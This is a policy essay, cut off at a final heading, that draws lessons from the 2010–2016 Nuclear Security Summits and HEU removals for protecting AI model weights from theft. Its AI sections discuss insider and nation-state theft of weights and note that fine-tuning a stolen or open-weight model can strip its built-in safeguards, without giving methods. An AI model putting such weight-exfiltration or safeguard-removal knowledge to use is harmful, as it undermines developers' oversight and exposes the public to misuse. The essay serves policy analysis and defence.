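# What the Nuclear Security Summits Can Teach About Protecting AI Model Weights from Theft

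## Fissile material and model weights: what could be stolen, and by whom

At four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, the leaders of more than 50 countries tried to keep the materials for a nuclear bomb away from thieves and terrorists. No treaty forced them to act. They made voluntary pledges and reported two years later on what they had done. AI companies and governments now need to protect model weights from theft. These are the very large files of numbers that make up an advanced AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Much of the protection that companies have promised for them also rests on voluntary pledges, so the summits are a natural place to look for lessons. How far the lessons apply depends a good deal on what a thief would take in each case and who the thief would be.

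### The materials for a bomb

Weapons-usable material means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. Mined uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, and an enrichment plant raises that share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use, counts uranium as highly enriched from 20% upward. Low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is enriched to less than 20%, fuels most nuclear power stations, and a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel.

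Getting one of these materials is the hardest step in making a crude bomb. Enriching uranium means separating isotopes that behave almost identically, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes this as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Producing the material took more than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, according to *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* by the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn (2009). Building a crude device from finished material takes much less work. Bunn quotes a US congressional study that judged that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly design and build" one using an ordinary machine shop.

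From this, Bunn argues that states can prevent nuclear terrorism altogether if they keep their stocks of HEU and plutonium under tight control. Terrorists would most likely have to steal the material, because they can't plausibly make it themselves and a hostile state is unlikely to hand any over, since investigators might trace it back and retaliation would follow.

A nuclear bomb requires only a small amount of fissile material. The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities", which are 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. People often mistake these figures for the minimum that a bomb requires, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.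 The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Rohlfing (2016), in *Nuclear Security Summits*, compares the size of the necessary HEU to a soccer ball and that of the plutonium to a grapefruit.

Existing stocks are far larger than those amounts. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. The plutonium alone comes to more than 70,000 significant quantities. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them. This military share matters for the summits because, as Rohlfing noted in 2016, international security agreements applied only to civilian material, leaving out about 83% of the total.

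### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A model's weights are the huge set of numbers that training adjusts, step by step, until the model's outputs are good. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI theft on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: computing time, data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of the early 2020s. A thief avoids these costs and needs only enough computing power to run the stolen copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

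The thief also gets rid of the safeguards. The company runs the model on its own servers, where it filters requests, watches for abuse and can close accounts, but none of this applies to a copy on somebody else's computers. Other safeguards are built into the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. The evidence on how well these hold up comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that other people can fine-tune such models (train them a little further) to get around the built-in safeguards. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also judged misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models. There is no obvious reason why a stolen model should be different, since the thief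 holds the same kind of file.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND left them out of its study partly because they are much harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) take up terabytes, while a description of its architecture is tiny and can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer". Many more employees also need that description for their daily work. A rival who obtains the secrets still has to pay for training, but can also apply them to every later model.

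### The thieves

Bunn found that insiders appear to have committed all but one of the documented thefts of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, and that an insider helped in the remaining case. Hiring trustworthy people is not enough, because they can be coerced. In 2004 robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping two managers' families to make the managers open the vault. The fear was that a terrorist group would buy stolen nuclear material, as Al Qaeda had repeatedly tried to do.

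Insiders matter just as much at an AI company because they, too, already have access. Criminals might want to use a capable model that nobody monitors, or to sell one. A rival firm could save years of research by stealing one. But foreign states are the threat that determines how strong the protection must be. RAND insisted on counting "high-priority operations by nation-states" among the threats, although discussions of corporate security often leave them out, and each higher level on its security scale corresponds to a stronger attacker.

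Most of the governments at the nuclear summits owned and guarded the material, and the thief was an outsider they all had reason to fear. But a government at an AI summit might itself be trying to steal model weights.

### A gap on the shelf

Uranium and plutonium are scarce, heavy and radioactive, and an operator can weigh and count them. If someone steals a kilogram, the plant has a kilogram less, and if police seize it, the thief no longer has it.

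These advantages are real but easy to overstate. A bomb's worth of either material fits in a suitcase, and according to Bunn it gives off too little radiation to endanger a smuggler or to be easily detected at a border. In virtually all the known thefts, nobody noticed the material was missing until police or border guards found it. The inventory was short, but nobody was checking it, or the measurements were too crude to show the loss.

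Stealing model weights leaves nothing missing from an inventory, because the thief makes a copy while the original stays in place and the company's service runs as before. The only traces are indirect, such as an unusual flow of data out of the network. RAND noted that the large size of the files makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It also noted that most staff can use a model without being able to read out the full weights, so a company can put a copy-resistant interface between them and the weights. Both help before a theft, but little can be done afterwards, because finding one copy on a seized disk does not show how many others exist. By 2024, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked permanently, according to RAND, which cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

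A count of nuclear material is only as accurate as the records behind it, and the American nuclear industry's records in the 1950s and 1960s could be very poor.

### Nuclear security before 2010

In 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided against requiring private companies to follow set rules for guarding and accounting for the government's nuclear material. It reasoned that companies "as prudent businessmen" would look after something so valuable, since they had to pay for losses and faced severe penalties for diverting material. GAO (1967), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the results of this policy at a uranium plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC).

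The plant's stock at the end of 1966 was worth about $12,000 per kilogram of uranium-235, so a significant quantity was worth some $300,000. A prudent businessman would have weighed that loss, but not the loss to a city if the material were used in a bomb. AI companies have a far stronger commercial motive to protect their weights, but relying on that motive could be the same mistake, because the owner's loss does not include the harm a theft could do to others.

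In the spring of 1965, NUMEC was closing out a large contract and could not find all the enriched uranium. The company suggested that much of it was stuck in about 700 used filters. It dug up its waste pits and recovered about 7.4 kg. That November, an AEC team calculated that the plant had lost 178 kg of uranium-235 since opening in 1957. The team attributed 84.2 kg to known causes such as drains, chimneys and buried waste. The other 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, was classed as "material unaccounted for", which is the gap between recorded and actual inventory after known losses are subtracted. The team found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out. The total loss was only 1.2% of the uranium the plant had received, so in a busy factory even a small percentage error can conceal the loss of enough uranium for several bombs.

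No investigation has settled what happened to the uranium. A second GAO review, in 1978, also ended without an answer, partly because the CIA and the FBI withheld documents (Federation of American Scientists, *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, 2010). Victor Gilinsky, a former nuclear regulator, has concluded that the uranium went to Israel. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, thinks the balance of evidence supports that conclusion.

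AEC inspectors had been criticising NUMEC's records for years before the loss. GAO complained that the AEC had relied on "encouragement and suggestions", which the company usually agreed to without following through. Binding rules came slowly. In January 1967 the AEC approved a requirement for written accounting procedures and a yearly inventory. Its first standards for physical protection took effect only in July 1970, and they were weak. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, from 1973, describes a plant with holes in the fence big enough for a person to get through, and guards who patrolled at the same times along the same routes.

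*A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) shows that government contracts carried security requirements for such material until October 1964, when the AEC dropped them for companies that were liable for losses. Bunn therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that before 1970 the AEC imposed "no rules at all" on how private companies secured it. But Bunn's larger point holds up well. American security improved in sudden steps, after the loss at Apollo, the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and industry resisted each new requirement as unnecessary, whatever the existing level of protection.

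Before the summits, the main effort abroad was the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two US senators who wrote the 1991 law behind it. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure or dismantle its weapons and materials, and later extended the work to other countries. According to *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016), by the end of 2008 this and related American programmes had improved security at 148 Russian storage sites and converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries from HEU to LEU. Russia had also diluted nearly 400 tonnes of HEU, which American power stations bought as fuel. Tobey helped run these programmes as a senior official, but the figures are specific enough to check. The work depended mostly on American money and Russian consent.

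Thefts continued nevertheless. NTI's *Securing The Bomb 2010* (2010), published in the month of the first summit, reported more than 18 documented cases of theft or loss of HEU or plutonium. The IAEA listed 18 cases from 1993 to 2007 that the states concerned had confirmed. Three of these were accidental losses, by Bunn's count, and five of the thefts involved less than a gram, possibly samples from a larger stock. The list also omitted well-documented thefts that states had not confirmed, including one of 1.5 kg of HEU in 1992. The known cases were therefore few and mostly small, but guards had hardly ever noticed a theft at the time, so nobody knew how many others there had been.

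No one could say which sites were the weakest, either. Bunn wrote in 2009 that most countries kept their security measures secret. Pakistan accepted advice and equipment from American experts but would not tell them where its nuclear sites were. Russian law forbade Russian specialists to share detailed assessments of remaining weaknesses with the Americans who were paying to fix them. Such secrecy has decent reasons behind it, since a list of weak points would also help thieves, and AI companies have commercial reasons as well. It remains an open question whether voluntary pledges made under peer pressure can protect something its owners would rather keep secret.

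## How the summits turned leaders' meetings into pledges

On 5 April 2009, less than three months into his presidency, Barack Obama gave a speech in Prague in which he called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security". According to the text published by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, he announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised to host a summit on nuclear security within the next year.

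Tobey traces the four-year deadline to a source outside government, a 2006 report by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier. The summit began as an idea in Obama's election campaign. Laura Holgate, who organised the meetings for the White House, described its origins to the nuclear engineer Tatsujiro Suzuki in a 2018 interview, *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*. She had found a campaign memo whose first draft suggested a meeting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A later draft added "other interested countries". When she started work in the summer of 2009, the file on the summit held only a couple of pieces of paper.

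### Guests, sherpas and an agreed text

Holgate's team chose about 50 countries from every continent, which together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. Holgate recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion, so the organisers held the meeting outside the United Nations and other existing bodies. This also let them avoid the UN's negotiating procedures.

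The White House invited states with and without nuclear weapons, and with large and small nuclear programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan came, although they have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Diehl and Humphrey explain in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* that the White House left out Iran, North Korea and Syria because it considered them in breach of their international obligations. Iran announced a rival conference to be held a few days later. Forty-seven countries took part in the summit, and 38 sent their head of state or government.

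Each leader left the negotiating to an appointed "sherpa", a senior official who could speak for the leader abroad and get other ministries to cooperate at home. Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, was the American sherpa, and Holgate was his deputy, or "sous-sherpa". The sherpas met three times before the first summit, Samore told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing to Preview The Nuclear Security Summit by Gary Samore*. They spent many of these meetings on seating, speaking order and the size of delegations, while Holgate and the other deputies worked on the text and the pledges.

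All 47 countries had to agree on the communiqué, the summit's closing statement. In it, the leaders endorsed Obama's four-year goal. A longer work plan listed steps towards it, such as ratifying treaties and converting research reactors from HEU to LEU. Neither document was binding, and the drafters hedged the work plan with phrases like "as appropriate" and "technically and economically feasible". To keep disputes out of both documents, they did not mention the proposed treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons, which Pakistan was blocking at the time. Military stocks were harder to leave out. Loukianova (2015), in *Improving Nuclear Security*, describes them as among the most difficult points in the negotiation. The leaders eventually acknowledged that states must secure all their nuclear material, including what is in weapons, but five years later Loukianova judged that the summits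 had still not tackled the problem.

When the first summit closed on 13 April 2010, a reporter asked about all the caveats. Samore answered, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, that countries guard their freedom of action in this field very jealously. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council for misusing civilian nuclear material, but it can only advise and assist on security against theft. Samore thought an agreement to give it similar powers over security was "not attainable", and that pursuing one would waste time governments needed to secure the material.

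### National pledges

The Americans therefore asked each guest to pledge something it could do without anyone else's consent. Officials called these national pledges "house gifts", after the present a visitor brings to the host.

The pledges were voluntary, but the United States prompted some of them. Officials in Washington worked out which step would help most in each country on the list, and Holgate told Suzuki that the result was "a customized set of wish lists". A request might be to ratify a treaty, write better regulations, give money to the IAEA or get rid of HEU. American embassies and senior officials then pressed each government to agree, sometimes offering technical help. The United States also pledged to invite a peer review mission, in which foreign experts would visit a research reactor in Maryland that runs on HEU. Rich countries had tended to see such missions as aid for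 weaker ones, and Holgate wanted to show that they were normal for every country.

A country could also pledge what it had already done. Chile's last HEU left the country in March 2010, a month before the summit. Britain's listed pledges included ratifying the UN convention on nuclear terrorism, which it had done the previous September. Kazakhstan promised only that it was "considering" an international training centre. Almost two years later, this was the only pledge on which *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann 2012) found no progress.

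These pledges were loose enough that people count them differently. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, give 60 national pledges for 2010 and about 100 more for 2012. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* gives 67 for 2010, from 30 countries, and Tobey gives more than 70. Most of the difference probably comes from how the host's own pledges are counted, since the White House listed nearly 60 pledges by other countries and the IAEA and announced 12 American ones separately.

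The totals for all four summits are much further apart. Tobey counts nearly 300 national pledges and Holgate counts 935. Tobey warns that it is often hard to tell a new commitment from work already under way, and a single national statement can contain one pledge or several, depending on how finely the counter divides it. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the countries did, but all 53 countries that ever attended made at least one national pledge.

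### Joint pledges

By the second summit, in Seoul in 2012, countries had carried out many of their first pledges and the organisers wanted something new. They invited groups of willing countries to make joint pledges, which officials called "gift baskets".

Any participant could propose a joint pledge, which needed support from some other countries, but not all of them. This made joint pledges much quicker to agree than the communiqué, which the sherpas refined word by word for months. In 2012 and 2014, each pledge had between 3 and 35 signatories. Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States promised to go on securing the old Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, which concerned only them, while 35 countries signed the 2014 joint statement on how to implement nuclear security.

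The contents were just as uneven. Belgium, France and the Netherlands pledged to stop using HEU to produce medical isotopes by 2015, subject to regulatory approval, and the United States agreed to supply them with HEU in the meantime so that hospitals would not run short. Nineteen countries promised to pass new laws against nuclear smuggling by the next summit. In another joint statement, Russia and the United States merely described what an existing initiative against nuclear terrorism was doing. More than half of the 2014 joint pledges were updates of earlier ones, often with a report on what the group had done since.

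A group could also use the format to disagree with the hosts. In 2014 a group of states that wanted faster disarmament issued a joint statement calling governments' nuclear weapons the greatest nuclear danger. The United States disagreed, and Holgate later described the statement as a "cri de coeur". But it did not delay the summit, though it might have if the group had insisted on putting it in the communiqué.

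The table below shows how the number of pledges changed over the summits. The counts of national pledges for 2010 and 2012 come from Cann and colleagues, and those for 2014 and 2016 come from Tobey. The counts of joint pledges come from the Arms Control Association.

| Summit | Countries | National pledges | Joint pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | 60 | none |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | about 100 | 13 |
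| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | more than 100 | 14 |
| Washington, 2016 | 52 | about 12 | 21 |

Participation in the joint pledges was never complete. Shortly before the last summit, Cann and colleagues found that Azerbaijan, Gabon, Saudi Arabia and two nuclear-armed states, China and India, had not signed any.

### Progress reports, and what they could not show

In November 2010 the sherpas met in Buenos Aires to prepare for the Seoul summit. Some wanted every country to report on its pledges in the same format, a matrix with set headings. Others objected strongly to having to account for nonbinding promises made at an ad hoc meeting, and many governments also assumed that good nuclear security depends on secrecy. The supporters gave up the matrix, and the sherpas settled for a general agreement that each country would report in whatever form it liked.

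More than 90% of the participants then published progress reports in 2012 and in 2014, and Egypt was the only one that published none in either year. This was a real change for such a secretive field. Cann and colleagues note that most governments had previously said little more about their nuclear security than a paragraph in a speech at the IAEA's annual conference. The new reports often ran to several pages, and many were longer and clearer in 2014 than in 2012.

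A legal duty to report had worked no better. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to protect such material and to report on how they did so. By the first summit, 29 countries had still not reported, according to Diehl and Humphrey. That is about 15% of the UN's members, compared with fewer than 10% of the summit countries. The comparison somewhat overstates the summits' advantage, because the UN's members include many small states with no nuclear industry and few officials to write reports. Still, it suggests that governments will report voluntarily if their leader must face the other leaders on a known date.

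Nobody could combine the reports into an overall picture. A country could describe its strengths and leave out the rest, as Cann pointed out before the Seoul summit. A reader might learn that a government had opened a training centre and ratified a treaty, but not whether the guards at its storage sites were any good. If the reports covered different things, nobody could compare two countries, or the same country in two different years.

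Cann also foresaw that governments would have trouble showing they had secured all vulnerable material in four years, because they had not agreed at the start on a way to track it. She cites an earlier programme as a warning. In 2002 the G8 countries promised to spend $20 billion over ten years on securing weapons materials. When they tried to assess the results near the end, members had published so little about their spending that the G8's own experts could describe only selected examples. In 2014 governments declared the four-year goal a success for civilian material, although the goal Obama set in Prague had covered all vulnerable nuclear material, with no exception for military stocks.

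Outsiders tried to fill the gap. Cann and colleagues profiled each of the 53 countries using progress reports, speeches at the IAEA and press coverage, and sent the draft profiles to the embassies in Washington for correction. Several governments replied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, published an index of nuclear security in 176 countries. Work like this made it harder for a government to forget a promise, but the researchers depended largely on what governments chose to publish.

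At the last summit, 17 countries proposed a template for reports, much like what the sherpas had rejected in Buenos Aires. By then, no further summit was planned where leaders could compare the results.

At the 2015 Paris climate conference, each country brought its own pledge, as at the nuclear summits, and all shared the goal of limiting global warming to two degrees. But they also agreed on a detailed system for monitoring and reporting, and on strengthening their pledges every five years. Cann and colleagues thought more consistent reporting would have helped the nuclear summits too, because it would have shown whether countries were doing enough. They added that it would take time to find out whether the Paris system worked.

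Some of this difference comes from the subject. Emissions can be measured in tonnes and HEU in kilograms, but there is no unit for a guard's honesty or a lock's quality, and the most useful details about security would also help a thief. Governments also have more reason to check on one another over climate, since a country that cuts emissions alone may lose business to those that do not. But these differences would not have stopped the sherpas from agreeing on a list of questions that every country had to answer in general terms, such as whether it requires armed guards at sites with HEU.

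### Industry and experts

Companies own much of the world's civilian nuclear material and run many of the plants, so governments could not carry out all their promises alone. From 2012 the hosts supported parallel summits for the nuclear industry and for independent experts. The industry summits brought together companies from about 35 countries. In 2016 the companies jointly promised to protect all their nuclear and radioactive material at least to the standards that the IAEA only recommends to governments. Tobey expected this to strengthen security a good deal if the companies kept their promise. Private companies hold the most valuable AI model weights, so the industry summits may be a closer precedent for AI than the leaders' meetings.

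The experts supplied ideas, including the four-year goal, and some pressure. Joyce Connery, who helped manage the 2010 summit, said that outside organisations could "say some things that we can't say as the government" and could persuade Congress to provide more money. But their influence had limits. At meetings organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, experts and sherpas discussed the principle that a national leader is responsible for nuclear security and cannot delegate that responsibility. American officials tried to put this into the 2016 communiqué, but negotiation with the other governments reduced it to "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

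### Why leaders acted

Physical protection is a technical subject, and ministers or regulators make most of the decisions about it. Tobey asked a senior American official who had attended all four summits why the White House brought in heads of government at all. The official had six reasons:

- Obama was extremely popular abroad, and other leaders wanted to be seen with him.
- A summit could bring results within months, while treaties take years to negotiate.
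- A fixed date would help to get approval for projects that had stalled in the bureaucracy.
- Governments would have to look into their own nuclear security in order to prepare their leaders.
- By attending, leaders would accept personal responsibility for the material, as the chief executives of companies that hold it already do.
- The heads of bodies such as the IAEA and Interpol would gain standing by sitting at the same table as presidents.

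Samore told Tobey that the main value of the summits was to create "an action forcing event", because leaders wanted to arrive with an achievement to display. In 2010 he told White House reporters that his team had used the summit "shamelessly as a forcing event". An official who wants a project approved normally has to compete with everything else on a minister's desk. But when the president is due in Washington on a fixed date in April and has nothing to announce, the project can fill that gap. Briefing the leaders also helped. Anne Harrington, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, observed that if the leader had to know about nuclear security, then so did the minister, and so on down.

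Several events of April 2010 fit this account. Malaysia, once a hub of a nuclear smuggling network, approved a long-awaited export control law days before the summit, and its prime minister got a private meeting with Obama. Argentina signed an agreement on radiation detectors for its ports on the last afternoon, too late to be included on Holgate's slide listing the pledges. Russia and the United States signed a protocol on disposing of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium each. They had concluded the underlying agreement in 2000 but had been unable to settle how to implement it for ten years.

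The plutonium deal also shows how hard it is to say what the summit itself achieved. Obama had been trying to improve relations with Russia since taking office, and American negotiators had stepped up the talks, so the two countries might have signed that year anyway. Even if the deadline produced the signature, disposal was not due to begin until 2018. A summit date can speed up a decision that depends on a leader's approval, but it does much less to speed up the years of engineering that may follow.

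It also helped that many projects needed only a final signature. After the Nunn-Lugar programme and its successors, specialists already knew which reactors to convert and which stocks to move. Without such a backlog, a leader who needs to announce something quickly may well settle for pledging another training centre.

The organisers' accounts differ on whether the leaders feared nuclear terrorism. Samore said in 2010 that the summit had removed doubts about the threat. Eight years later Holgate told Suzuki that the organisers had "papered over the lack of a common threat perception". She thought most of the countries did not really believe in the danger and went along because they would meet Obama and did not want to be left out. Her account is more convincing because it reflects badly on her own work and because she had by then spent time with the same governments at the IAEA in Vienna.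 If she is right, countries can make useful pledges without agreeing on how serious the threat is, which is somewhat encouraging for AI, where governments also disagree about the danger. But a country that acts mainly to please the host has little reason to continue once the summits end, and Holgate named complacency as the biggest threat after them.

### Weaknesses of the format

If each of the 50 heads of delegation at the 2010 summit had spoken for ten minutes, the speeches would have lasted more than eight hours. Obama wanted a conversation, so the organisers asked for short contributions and, in The Hague in 2014, had the leaders work through a scenario in which they had to respond to a radioactive device. Some officials had misgivings about testing presidents in this way, but Tobey judges the exercises a great success. Even so, almost everything of substance had to be ready before the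 leaders arrived.

The agenda was also narrow for leaders who usually meet to discuss all of trade or security. This helped at first, because countries that disagreed about disarmament or Iran could still agree that terrorists should not have plutonium. But it was harder to keep leaders interested in it for four meetings. In 2012 South Korea, which has no weapons-usable material, widened the agenda to include the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry, and nuclear safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The new topics mattered to more countries but had less to do with preventing a nuclear bomb.

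By the end, many participants were tired of the summits. Werner Bauwens, the Belgian sherpa, compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it." By Tobey's count, national pledges fell from more than 100 in 2014 to about 12 in 2016. Countries had by then taken many of the easy steps. There was also no later summit where leaders would have to answer for new promises, and Cann and colleagues had warned just before the 2016 meeting that this might make countries less ambitious. These counts aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Joint pledges also rose to 21, so some of the effort may have moved there.

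Finally, the summits depended heavily on Barack Obama. Between 2008 and 2009, confidence in the American president rose by an average of more than 38 percentage points in the 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed. Organisers cannot plan for such popularity, and it did not win over every leader. Vladimir Putin reportedly got on badly with Obama, and Tobey thinks this may have been one reason Russia, which holds more weapons-usable material than any other country, stayed away from the 2016 summit.

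## Removing highly enriched uranium from whole countries

At the first summit, Chile, Mexico and Ukraine pledged to give up all their HEU. These promises were easier to check than promises of better training, because the uranium either leaves the country or stays. Most of it was fuel for research reactors, which make neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes rather than electricity. The United States and the Soviet Union had supplied much of this fuel during the Cold War.

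### The steps of a removal

The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, a programme of the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), organised most of the removals. It worked with the reactors' owners, the IAEA and often Russia.

The reactor first has to stop using HEU. Its owners can close it or convert it to LEU, if an LEU fuel fits the core and still gives enough neutrons. Some of the most powerful research reactors had no such fuel.

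The HEU then usually goes back to the country that supplied it. Russia took back Soviet-supplied fuel under a 2004 agreement with the United States. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), an audit of the American programme, fresh (unused) fuel returned to the United States goes to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, and spent fuel goes to Idaho or to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

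A crew can load fresh HEU into casks and fly it out. Spent fuel is highly radioactive, so it needs heavy shielding and usually travels by rail or sea. The radiation also deters thieves, so IAEA guidelines let a country guard spent fuel less strictly while it gives off more than 100 rad an hour at one metre, which could kill someone who stayed at that distance for several hours. But the radiation fades over the years, so old fuel in a disused reactor becomes easier to steal.

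Before a shipment, the IAEA has the country's declaration of its stock, which inspectors can check on site. NNSA records every removal by site, amount, type of material and month. GAO's auditors reviewed these records and went to Savannah River to question the staff responsible for the material that had arrived. After many shipments, a plant mixes the HEU with other uranium to make LEU.

### Ukraine

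On 6 April 2010, six days before the first summit opened, Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council decided to give up all the country's HEU, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). President Viktor Yanukovych took the pledge to Washington, with the next summit as the deadline.

Three research institutions held the material, in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Sevastopol in Crimea. The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012) puts the total at 234 kg, which went to Russia in six operations. The first, in May 2010, took 56 kg of spent fuel from Kyiv by train. In late December, planes removed fresh HEU: 25 kg from Sevastopol, 16 kg from Kharkiv and 10 kg from Kyiv. According to NNSA (2010), two flights had first brought in LEU to replace the HEU in Kyiv and Kharkiv, so neither institute had to rely on a promise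 of replacement fuel. CBS News reported that ice storms delayed the operation for days.

By the end of 2010, Ukraine had removed 107 kg of its highly enriched uranium, slightly less than the half it had promised by then, according to Cann and colleagues. The last 19 kg, spent fuel from the Kyiv reactor, left by rail in four containers in March 2012. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012) records that the containers crossed the Russian border on 25 March, the day before the Seoul summit opened.

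The United States led the work and paid for most of it, with a contribution from Britain. In return, Ukraine received the LEU fuel, new safety equipment and a promise of a modern neutron source in Kharkiv, where its scientists could do research and make medical isotopes without HEU. Cann and colleagues expected this help to cost more than $60 million. Obama also publicly congratulated Yanukovych.

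Two years after the last shipment, Russia seized Crimea, and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. Cann and colleagues argue that any HEU still in Ukraine would have been at greater risk of theft or diversion. The danger would have come from the disorder, when guards may not know which government they work for or whether it will pay them. Russia itself had little to gain from 25 kg of HEU in a Sevastopol university, since it already held more than 600 tonnes.

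### Chile and Japan

Chile had only 18 kg of HEU, held at the La Reina and Lo Aguirre nuclear centres, and had shipped it out before the first summit began. NNSA removed more than 400 radioactive sources at the same time. According to GAO, the US Department of Energy pays for removals from all but high-income countries, and the World Bank did not yet class Chile as high-income in 2010. Chile therefore no longer had to guard the material, and it could announce in Washington that the removal was complete. Canada gave about $5 million towards converting Mexico's reactor and removing its HEU, which had left by March 2012.

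Japan's Fast Critical Assembly, a facility for reactor experiments, held more than 500 kg of HEU and separated plutonium, over twice as much as all of Ukraine had. Japan finished shipping it to the United States in time for the 2016 summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* calls this the largest single removal of the summit process. American policy is to charge high-income countries a fee, so Japan had less to gain financially than Ukraine.

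At the same summit, Japan pledged to remove all the HEU from another research facility, the Kyoto University Critical Assembly. Japan kept this promise too, although no further summit was planned. NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* announced the removal.

### Adding up the kilograms and the countries

Cann and colleagues put the material recovered or eliminated through the summits at more than 1.5 tonnes, Tobey at more than 3 tonnes, and the last summit's official website, Nuclear Security Summit 2016, at more than 3.2 tonnes.

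GAO's audit explains most of the gap. It accepted 1,616 kg for April 2009 to December 2013. It left out 22 kg from sites inside the United States and two amounts that NNSA had claimed but spent nothing on: 1,240 kg that Britain had diluted at Dounreay in Scotland, almost all of it in the 1980s and 1990s, and 112 kg that Japan had diluted at an unknown date. Adding all three back gives 2,990 kg, which fits the "nearly 3000 kilograms" in the White House's *Advancing Global Nuclear Security* (2014). GAO gives 134 kg for 2014, and Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 1* gives about 130 kg for 2015. These bring the total to the figure on the summit website.

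| Material | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Removed or diluted, April 2009 to December 2013 (GAO) | 1,616 |
| Diluted in Britain, mostly decades earlier | 1,240 |
| Diluted in Japan, date unknown | 112 |
| Removed from sites inside the United States | 22 |
| Removed in 2014 | 134 |
| Removed in 2015 | about 130 |
| Total | about 3,250 |

So about 40% of the larger total is British and Japanese uranium that NNSA had only confirmed was gone. Without the amounts that GAO rejected, about 1,880 kg remains for the period from the Prague speech to the end of 2015. Cann and colleagues start counting a year later, at the first summit, so their lower figure is compatible with this. The table ends before Japan's 500 kg left in 2016.

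The country counts differ for similar reasons. GAO lists 11 countries and Taiwan as cleared of HEU between April 2009 and the end of 2013, where "cleared" means less than 1 kg remains. Switzerland and Uzbekistan followed in 2015, which gives Tobey's total of 13 countries plus Taiwan. Cann and colleagues mention twelve countries but date only ten. Their dated list starts in April 2010, so it omits Chile, Libya, Romania and Turkey, which had all finished before the first summit. It also includes Jamaica, which probably had too little HEU to count under the 1 kg rule.

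Cann and colleagues also report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell by eight, from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015, although they list ten countries as cleared of HEU. The counts may differ because they use different thresholds, or because some countries gave up their HEU but kept some plutonium.

A region declared free of HEU can still have some. In a 2016 fact sheet, the White House declared all of South America free of HEU, but in 2026 NNSA removed 13.5 kg from a Venezuelan reactor that had been shut since the early 1990s. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) gives its enrichment as "just above 20%", so it may have been counted as low-enriched uranium in 2016.

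### Would the uranium have left anyway?

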